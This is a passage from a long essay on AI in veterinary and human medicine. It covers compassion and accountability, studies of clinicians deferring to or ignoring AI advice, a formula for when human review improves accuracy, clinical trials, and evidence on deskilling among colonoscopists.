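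The survey confirms that the diagnosis does not settle the decision, since every vet had the same facts. But it also means that an animal's life may depend on whether the vet on duty owns a dog, and a critic could reasonably prefer software that applied one published rule to every case. The rule would still reflect somebody's values, but other people could at least read it and challenge it.

The better reason to involve a vet is that the Labrador has interests but cannot speak for them. The owner has the legal power to decide, and may be too attached to let him go or too short of money to keep him. A vet can refuse to end a healthy animal's life, or tell an owner that it is time to stop treatment. Deleu's "never" makes most sense as a rule about who should have that authority. People could one day give it to software, but better diagnosis would not be a reason to do so.

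A vet can therefore be negligent even when the diagnosis is right. If she follows the recommendation to amputate without checking whether his hips could bear the extra weight, she has deferred to the software on a question that its diagnosis did not answer. She would also have trouble defending a consultation in which she mentioned only the $5,000 operation.

### Someone who cares and can answer for the decision

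Compassion means understanding what someone feels, being concerned for them and wanting to relieve their suffering. Those who think AI cannot replace it argue that AI has no concern for anyone, that people in distress need or deserve real concern, and that a caring relationship requires someone who can be held accountable for it.

In the best-known version of this argument, the bioethicist Jodi Halpern and the philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather argued in 2021 that simulating empathy with AI is both impossible and immoral, according to San Francisco State University's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021). They reasoned that it is impossible because AI cannot experience emotion, and immoral because patients in distress deserve human empathy. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) cites them among the writers who think that in some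 settings, such as therapy and long-term illness, patients must perceive that the carer is genuinely motivated to help. On this view, the carer has to help because she thinks the patient's well-being matters in itself, and saying the right words isn't enough.

Critics reply that this demands more of AI than of doctors. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. A doctor who feels nothing can still pass as empathic under that definition, and AI could plausibly meet it too.

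Part of this dispute is about what "empathy" means. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* divides it into recognising a feeling, sharing it, and caring enough to act. AI will probably do well at recognising feelings, but current AI does not share them or care. If so, Halpern and her colleagues are wrong about empathy in the narrow sense often used in health care, but right about compassion.

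The claim that AI cannot feel could become false if a different kind of machine were built, though better diagnosis would not affect it. Earlier predictions about AI and empathy have held up poorly. Lantos recalls in *Empathy in the Age of AI* that, for years, thoughtful physicians assumed AI would do the paperwork and could never be empathic, leaving doctors free to be more humane. They assumed this before chatbots became common.

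The claim that patients deserve human empathy is a moral one, so no advance in AI could refute it. It rules out replacing clinicians with AI, but still allows them to use AI for help. Santi, a vet who admits that she can be too blunt, uses ChatGPT to soften her emails to clients. Some of the wording is ChatGPT's, but she cares about the client and still decides to send the email.

The argument needs some adjustment for animals. The Labrador cannot wonder whether the vet's concern is sincere. He needs her to handle him gently and make an effort to find out where it hurts, which a caring vet is more likely to do. His owner is the one who needs sympathy. In the survey by Kiss and colleagues, owners who felt supported by their vet reported less distress and more satisfaction with the euthanasia. This is only a correlation among people who chose to answer an online questionnaire, and less distressed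 owners may remember their vets more kindly.

The vet's coldness to the Labrador's owner would not normally entitle her to damages. Answerability matters much more in law. Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, lists it as one of three elements of care, along with responding to needs as they change and treating the patient as a particular person instead of a case. In his example, a patient goes home from hospital and receives automated messages about pain and fever. The system may catch warning signs, but nobody is there to notice what the patient leaves out, or to take responsibility for misreading an ambiguous reply.

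Wagner objects to AI that takes the clinician's place in the relationship, but not to AI that assists a clinician who remains accountable. If software asks the Labrador's owner every evening how the dog is, and she writes "fine, a bit quiet", Wagner's test is whether a vet reads the reply and might phone her.

Parsons and Rodman go further and argue that accountability is the clinician's enduring role. They define it as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows". They think clinicians who must answer for the result weigh the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". A doctor who expects to see the patient again also considers which choice would preserve the relationship if things went badly. Patients interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* also thought AI was objective about data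 but couldn't bear moral responsibility for medical decisions.

This argument would hold even if diagnosis were perfect, because the Labrador's vet would still be acting under uncertainty about the dog's hips and the owner's money. But a company can also be held accountable for a decision, at least financially. Doctronic, which is testing AI prescription renewals in Utah, already has malpractice insurance. If accountability is meant to compensate people who are injured, an insured company may do that better than a doctor.

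Having something to lose can also make decisions worse. The migraine doctor who keeps prescribing Oldrug because she fears a lawsuit has a stake in the outcome, and most of her patients are worse off as a result. A vet whose practice earns $5,000 from an amputation also has a stake. Parsons and Rodman's argument depends on clinicians having the right kind of stake, which is much harder to guarantee than legal liability.

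But they add that a clinician truly owns a decision only if she still reasons about it. A doctor who approves four hundred recommendations a day without thinking would be liable for them, but she would not be doing the job that they say AI cannot do. Their argument therefore does not support keeping a human in the loop only to take the blame.

### The clinicians whom owners actually meet

Some vets accept much of this and still expect AI to replace many of them. Khuly lists the usual reasons why vets will always be necessary, including the physical exam and human contact, and agrees with them all. But she also writes that "in the long run, AI will replace many of our jobs". Both can be true, because a practice may always need a vet but need fewer of them.

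In Khuly's worst case, technicians with AI do most of the clinical work, a few vets supervise them and talk to clients, and corporate owners keep the savings. This is awkward for anyone who defends the profession by its human touch, because if talking to clients is the one thing AI can't do, employers might hire vets only for that. Khuly's answer is that vets must keep personal responsibility for what happens to their patients.

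Santi is blunter, concluding that vets' jobs are at risk and that their best protection is a bond with the client. After her mother fell ill and made more than a dozen visits to various specialists, the family decided that their favourite health care provider was ChatGPT. It explained things in plain English, gave them room to express fear and never ended the conversation after fifteen minutes to see another patient. When Santi moved to the night shift at a practice with thirteen vets, her regular clients began to bring in pets with itchy ears at ten o'clock on a Saturday night. They clearly wanted her in particular, but they were choosing between vets and had no chatbot to consult.

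Her family's experience points to a weakness in all three arguments, which compare AI with a clinician who is curious, wise and kind. Many patients never meet one. Chida concedes that health systems push doctors towards documentation and protocols, so that some only ask their questions and announce a plan. She thinks AI could probably replace those doctors in the coming decades. According to *Speaking Up*, vets can fall short too, because many claim to follow the paediatrician model but may fail to speak up for the animal in practice.

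In the University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, Jeremy Howick, who studies empathy in health care, blames the health care system for AI's apparent advantage, which he calls "a symptom, not the disease". He proposes less paperwork and enough time for each consultation. The Hastings Center's *Artificial Empathy* similarly describes physicians under constant pressure to do more in less time, until human connection becomes another task to finish quickly. It adds that empathy can decline during medical training, so longer appointments might not be enough.

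AI could provide some of that time by taking over the notes. Deleu asks whether vets will use the time they save to give each patient more attention. Khuly's prediction about corporate owners suggests that practices may book more appointments instead. The same software allows either, so the outcome depends on whoever sets the schedule.

That choice could eventually affect the law. Wagner fears that as people get used to automated care, they will expect correct procedure and stop expecting a response to them as individuals. Courts judge a vet at least partly by what competent colleagues do. If most practices gave owners in the Labrador owner's position eight minutes and a printed list of options, a vet who did the same could argue that this was ordinary care.

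## Whether clinicians catch the AI's errors

Any rule that keeps a human in the loop relies on the human noticing when the AI is wrong. This includes the Royal College's demand for scrutiny and the standard that Froomkin and colleagues prefer, AI plus meaningful human review. When researchers tested whether clinicians notice errors by deliberately giving them wrong advice, many followed it. In other experiments, clinicians ignored good advice, which matters more as the software improves.

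### How accurate AI is on its own

MAI-DxO is a Microsoft program that has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor ranks the most likely diseases, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth monitors the cost, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. Microsoft's researchers published the program's results in the journal Science on 22 October 2026.

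*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. The doctor or program starts with two or three sentences, for example about a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding near her tonsils, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model holds the case file and reveals only the information requested. If the real doctors never ran a test that is ordered, this model makes up a plausible result. A third model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 counts as correct because the treatment would be much the same as for the exact diagnosis.

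MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the program scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The journal's cases exaggerate the gap between AI and ordinary medical care. The journal publishes them because they baffled people. A hospital would normally bring in specialists for such cases, but Microsoft compared its program with general physicians working alone. Every case also ends in a diagnosis worth publishing, so the cases don't measure how often the program would diagnose disease in people who have little wrong with them. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the gap there is smaller but still large.

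Simulation also removes the part of the job that Chida and the veterinary educators care about most, because the simulated patient answers every question accurately and in clinical language, and someone has already examined her competently. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the researchers will next test the program on patients in a Boston hospital's emergency waiting room.

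In a test on emergency-room cases earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) notes that the model worked from text alone, without the images, sounds and nonverbal cues that a doctor at the bedside has to deal with.

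A doctor who checks a good program's diagnosis of a written case is now often less accurate than the program. She has to find its few mistakes without adding too many of her own.

### Deliberately wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment, from 2023, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

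Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Nine readers are too few to settle how much experience helps, but both studies suggest that beginners are the easiest to mislead.

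Chatbots can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six.

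The group shown the AI's errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. This gap is an average over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without AI errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even against other evidence. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show that automation bias caused the whole gap. The physicians with correct recommendations may have done better than they would have alone, so some of the 14 points could come from help that the other group did not get.

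Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* by recording each doctor's initial answer. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. The AI's errors were its own, as the researchers planted none.

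The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 decisions the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 (about 65%). This is much better than Dratsch's radiologists did, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

All these experiments contain more AI errors than a clinician would meet with a good tool. The advice was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and in half of the altered cases in Pakistan. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, or about one in 44. Fewer errors mean fewer misled doctors, but a pathologist who has correctly agreed with the software forty times in a row is probably less alert on the next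 case than one who caught an error ten minutes ago. Short experiments with many errors may therefore underestimate how often doctors would accept each error.

### Good advice that doctors leave out

Some clinicians trust AI too little. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one common measure, yet giving them its output did not improve their accuracy on average. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose Harvard team ran the study, told the *Third annual transplant AI symposium* that the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight, which he calls automation neglect.

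*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a recent chatbot. Its 2026 revision includes a randomised study in which 101 American generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for cases based on real questions from doctors to specialists. The plans they wrote with access to GPT-5.4 were better than those they wrote without AI, but still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. When the physicians used the chatbot, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average, and they often left its appropriate suggestions out of their plans.

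The physicians would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the chatbot, if they had added every recommendation it gave them. But they should not necessarily have done so, because the scoring heavily penalised missing items, including advice and follow-up that a generalist might leave to someone else. Some omissions may have been sensible. Wu and colleagues also found that following an AI system's recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Most of these severe errors were things the AI had left out, which are hard for a reviewer to catch because there is nothing on the screen to disagree with.

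Specialists may be the least likely to accept good advice from an AI. According to Medical Economics, about three-quarters of studies on the subject found that people override algorithms even after being told the algorithm is more accurate, and the tendency is strongest in highly trained experts. If so, the experience that helped radiologists reject false alarms could also make them reject correct ones.

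### When a second look helps

Whether review makes decisions more accurate depends on both kinds of mistake. Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether the terrier's leg is broken. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overrides. After her review, the share of right answers is

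*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first part is the correct answers that she leaves alone, and the second is the errors that she fixes. Suppose she corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides a tenth of its correct answers. Over 1,000 radiographs:

| AI alone | Errors she fixes | Right answers she spoils | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 | 70 | 78% |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 82% |
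| 90% | 50 | 90 | 86% |
| 95% | 25 | 95 | 88% |

A clinician who catches the same share of errors (*c*) and wrongly overrides the same share of correct answers (*f*) with both tools improves on the 80% tool's accuracy but lowers the 90% tool's, because the better tool makes fewer errors for her to fix and gives more correct answers that she might override. Her review leaves accuracy unchanged when the tool's own accuracy (*a*) equals *c*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 83% here. If she still caught half of the 95% tool's errors, she would improve its accuracy only by wrongly overriding fewer than about one in 38 of its correct answers.

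Chanda and colleagues published counts that can be put into this formula. The AI's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors ended up right in 31 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, so *c* was about 0.34. They ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right, so *f* was about 0.10. With these values, the formula gives the 82.6% accuracy that the researchers reported for doctors using the AI. The AI made the doctors much more accurate, but they were still about five points less accurate than the AI alone.

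Epocrates describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which pairing people with an AI model improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. In one comparison, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using it had a median of 76%. Radiology may be an exception, because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there.

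In the large study that Berz cites, groups of doctors and AI systems beat groups of AI systems alone, but a computer combined their separate diagnoses. No doctor had to decide whether to believe the AI, so the study doesn't show that doctors catch its errors. A doctor who sees the AI's answer and trusts her instincts will find it much harder to combine the two opinions well.

The formula treats all errors alike, although a displaced fracture is worse for the terrier than a few unnecessary weeks in a splint. It also doesn't allow a third answer, such as "X-ray it again in ten days", which is often the best response to a disagreement. And *c* and *f* would change as tools improved. The remaining errors would probably be subtler, which would lower *c*, and growing trust would lower both.

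The formula undermines the idea that human review is an extra safeguard with no downside, but it doesn't show that hospitals should remove the doctor. In most of medicine the practical alternative to a doctor with AI is still a doctor without it, and AI usually helps by that comparison. To find out whether review works, a hospital would need to measure *f* as well as *c*, but incident reports will mostly cover AI errors that somebody missed.

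### Trials with real patients

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test AI Consult, a tool that reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means there is a problem to look at before going on. Their 2025 study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool than among those without it.

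Clinicians ignored many of the red signals at first. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red signal fell from more than a third to about a fifth after Penda had colleagues promote the tool and gave clinicians feedback on how they used it. The study did not show that patients recovered better. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group felt no better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and chance could explain the difference.

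In breast screening, the strongest evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. For half the women in the trial, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the software's scores and its marks on the images.

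They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, with 44% fewer readings and hardly any more false alarms. The final results, published in The Lancet in 2026, covered the cancers that appeared between screenings, many of which radiologists might have caught earlier. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported reading was no worse by this measure.

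MASAI also suggests that radiologists can resist many warnings. The makers designed the software to give its top score to roughly one mammogram in ten, but the radiologists called back only about one woman in fifty. They must have dismissed most of the high scores, usually correctly, because few women with high scores had cancer. The radiologists were specialists doing a familiar task, and they knew that most alarms would be false.

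Neither trial isolated the cases in which the AI was wrong, so neither gives a value for *c*. Both tested whole arrangements, including training and rules about who reads what, and these did better than ordinary care. Neither trial had a group of patients whom the AI handled alone, so they can't show whether the clinicians improved on the AI.

### What makes clinicians look harder

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested one possible remedy, having clinicians decide before they see the AI's answer, in a randomised trial with 70 American physicians. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% on written cases and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. Without AI the score was 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored nearly nine points higher than those who answered first.

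This is a poor result for deciding first, but the trial did not test deference. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so anything that made physicians follow its advice more often would have raised their scores. Chanda's physicians are better evidence, because they all decided first and still gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it.

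In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians in the second group pasted their own answers into the chatbot along with the case. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to analyse the case independently first, but the transcripts suggested that the physicians' answers influenced it. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore probably give the chatbot the facts and withhold her own diagnosis until it has answered.

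Deciding first at least lets the clinician record what she thought before the software could influence her, as the terrier's veterinarian did in her notes.

Showing uncertainty has worked better, at least in one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a score for each recommendation, marked with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

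The researchers set the lights by averaging ratings by three other language models from different developers. So the physicians had a second AI opinion as well as a display of uncertainty, and much of the benefit may have come from the second opinion. The method would fail where all the models make the same mistake, and a green light beside a wrong answer could be worse than no light.

Rajpurkar's findings on chest X-rays also support showing AI output selectively. AI helped most when it was confident and the clinician was unsure, while uncertain AI advice did harm. He proposes letting AI read the cases it is confident about and giving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. This may well be more accurate than having a radiologist glance at every case. But no human would check the cases the AI read, and the professional bodies do not accept that.

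AI explanations have been disappointing, given how much US device law relies on them. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure, some with advice from a deliberately biased AI. The biased advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when it came with an image showing which part of the X-ray the AI had relied on. The difference could be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews this work and also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues. In that study, explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnosis they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

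Citations can be even more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and the doctor's initial answer was right, doctors who found no support in the sources kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The difference is large enough to take seriously despite the small numbers.

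This is a problem for the independent-review test in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which assumes that a doctor who can see the basis of a recommendation will rely on it less. These doctors looked at the basis, and it convinced some of them of the wrong answer. They were not careless, because a supporting source was usually a good sign. The AI was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors who checked its sources found support, and only 66% of the time when they did not. A court would find it difficult to call such a doctor negligent.

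Explanations should help most when they give the clinician something to check on the patient, as the terrier's fracture mark does. A heat map over half the lung or a plausible textbook sentence gives the clinician nothing to check.

Twenty hours of training on AI's faults was not enough on its own to ensure that the physicians in Pakistan caught the AI's errors. The trial had no untrained group to compare them with, so the course may still have helped. But a hospital could not rely on a similar course as its main protection.

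### What is known about veterinarians

Studies of veterinary image software are fewer and smaller, and most cover the chest. Kim and colleagues (2022) used radiographs of 481 dogs to test software that detects fluid in the lungs caused by heart failure. Its results matched the radiologist's for 92% of the dogs, but the radiologist confirmed only 56% of its positive results. The radiologist found the condition in only 46 dogs, and the software marked 42 of those and 33 others.

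Müller and colleagues (2022) tested software for detecting fluid around the lungs. It found 90% of the cases and correctly identified 82% of the healthy chests, but the test included only 11 healthy chests, so the second figure could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

Ndiaye and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison, with more encouraging results. They gave 50 sets of dog and cat radiographs to a commercial program and 11 veterinary radiologists. The program described findings almost as well as the best of the radiologists, though it did not suggest diagnoses. It was better at confirming that something was normal than at detecting abnormalities. If the same holds for legs, a mark on the terrier's radiograph would be weaker evidence of a problem than the absence of a mark would be of a normal leg.

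No study appears to have given veterinarians deliberately wrong AI advice to measure how much they defer to it. The closest study is by Boissady and colleagues (2020), who compared a program, unaided veterinarians, and veterinarians using the program on 120 chest radiographs. The program was wrong in 10.7% of its judgements, unaided veterinarians in 16.8%, and veterinarians using the program in 17.2%.

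Those veterinarians gained nothing from a tool that was clearly better than they were, so they must have rejected much of its correct advice or followed it mainly when it was wrong. The first seems more likely, because the software was new to them and they had little reason to trust it. Veterinarians who have used such software daily for three years might behave very differently.

Until someone tests veterinarians, the human studies are the best guide, though they don't give a clear answer. A veterinarian in general practice reads all kinds of radiographs without a radiologist's training, so she is more like Dratsch's inexperienced readers than the experts. But those readers had only the image and the AI's suggestion, while she can also examine the dog. An experiment could test whether this helps by giving fifty such veterinarians radiographs with some false fracture marks and telling only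 half of them where the dog was sore.

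## Whether relying on AI weakens clinical skill

Experiments that give clinicians wrong AI advice can't show how years of using AI affect their own ability, because they test clinicians while the AI's answer is in front of them. Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that doctors would lose the skill they need to check the AI. Researchers have since begun to test this prediction, mostly in doctors who perform colonoscopies.

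### Losing a skill, never gaining it, or learning it wrong

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* follows Berzin and Topol in separating deskilling from two related risks. In never-skilling, a clinician fails to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have taught it. In mis-skilling, a clinician learns the AI's errors as if they were correct.

Suppose a veterinarian reads radiographs for fifteen years and then uses fracture software for three. If she now misses cracks she would once have seen, her loss of skill is called deskilling. A new graduate who has had the software since her first week might never learn to search a bone methodically. If the software often marks the normal vessel channel in the radius as a fracture, she might also learn to mistake it for one, even with the software off.

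To prove deskilling, researchers would need to test experienced clinicians without AI before and after a period of using it. They would also need a similar group who never used it, because patients and working conditions change over time. Never-skilling involves students who have not yet learned the skill, so there is no earlier performance to compare. Researchers would have to train some students with AI and some without, then test both groups unaided, preferably years later. A test for mis-skilling would have to include cases that the AI gets wrong, to see whether trainees repeat its mistakes on their own.

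Mis-skilling has the weakest evidence. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points to clinicians who gave up a correct judgement after wrong AI advice, but following an error once doesn't show that they would repeat it later.

### Nineteen Polish colonoscopists

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into bowel cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

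In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked back at colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics. They compared detection rates in the three months or so before and after the clinics introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the screen. The clinics installed the software in November and December 2021 for a trial that turned it on for some days and off for others. The researchers excluded each clinic's first 100 procedures after installation to give the doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

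Before the software was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Romańczyk said the result surprised him and attributed it partly to overreliance on AI.

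But the mix of patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics had room for more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't account for, and the records lacked a reason for referral in 37% of cases.

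Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at the clinic that started highest, but only from 21.7% to 20.9% at the one that started lowest. It fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men. There is no obvious reason why software would harm women's skills so much more than men's.

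The detection rate on days with AI, 25.3%, is the hardest figure to explain by deskilling. It is lower than the doctors' rate before they had any AI, although that difference could be chance. In 20 randomised trials, such software raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. Either the doctors had declined so much that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility that doctors in the trials' comparison groups had been deskilled, which would make the software look better than it is.

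The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed the same, so if the doctors did miss more growths, these were probably mostly the less dangerous ones.

Three months is also a very short time to forget how to do something after 28 years of doing it. A lapse of attention seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A doctor who looks less carefully on a day without AI, because she will have it again the next day, still has her skill, but she may miss something that harms her patient.

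In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors may be reallocating their skill. With software to help detect polyps, they could put more effort into exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about each growth. The Polish data can't confirm this because they don't include how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials to determine whether the effect is real.

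### What happened in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in a trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. These polyps are easier to record than adenomas, which need a laboratory result to confirm.

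| Doctors | Before AI | AI on | AI off again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days between AI days |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI removed |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI removed |

Neither Norwegian group had clearly gained or lost skill once the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. A temporary effect would fit a lapse in attention.

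But the Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase, and improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

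In a three-year study, Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline after they began using it, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

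The colonoscopy evidence gives some reason to worry about doctors who switch between working with and without AI, but little reason to think that experienced doctors permanently lose their ability. It all comes from one visual task, and nobody knows whether a physician who asks a chatbot for a list of diagnoses every day for five years would become worse at making the list herself.

### An incomplete list and some embarrassment

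Medical educators worry more about trainees. Simar Bajaj, a Stanford medical student and journalist, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon at Johns Hopkins, argued in the Guardian in 2026 that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may recover the ability, but one who never learned may not. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), sets out their reasoning. A trainee asked to list the possible diagnoses used to struggle, produce an incomplete list and learn from what she had left out, sometimes with embarrassment. Bajaj and Sakran think this struggle was the point of the exercise, but a trainee can now skip it by asking OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, for a nearly perfect list that includes diagnoses she never considered.

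Experienced doctors can accept this argument and still use AI constantly. Rachael Bedard does so in her own practice, but in *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026), she worries about her students and residents. She is confident that she has mastered what doctors do, but less confident that she can keep up with the facts. In Hill's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, similarly says that he knows what to ask and can tell a good answer from "a dumb answer", whereas a first-year student can't.

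It is plausible that relying on AI harms beginners' clinical skill, but not all research on learning supports this. Psychologists describe an "expertise reversal effect", in which guidance helps people who don't yet have a mental framework for a subject but can hinder those who do. This suggests that beginners need guidance most, so whether AI harms them would depend on whether it guides their thinking or just gives them answers.

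### AI that asks for the answer first

Students seem to learn well from some AI teaching. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention*, 99 medical students took tests after AI-assisted learning and after traditional learning. A month later they had kept 61% of their original score with AI and 36% without it. The tests measured knowledge, so they don't show whether the students could diagnose a patient.

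*Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviewed three randomised trials with 281 medical students who had never done surgery. In one trial, students taught by an AI tutor performed about as well as those taught by a human expert, and in another they performed better. In these trials, the AI watched students do the task themselves and corrected them.

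Jeremiah Pouncy, the Cornell veterinary student, uses AI in much the same way. He writes in AAHA's magazine that he gives it his course notes and has it teach him a section. It then asks him questions about cases, which he answers aloud. It tells him where he went wrong and adjusts the next section. He still has to produce an answer and learn what was wrong with it, as Bajaj and Sakran want, but without a senior doctor watching.

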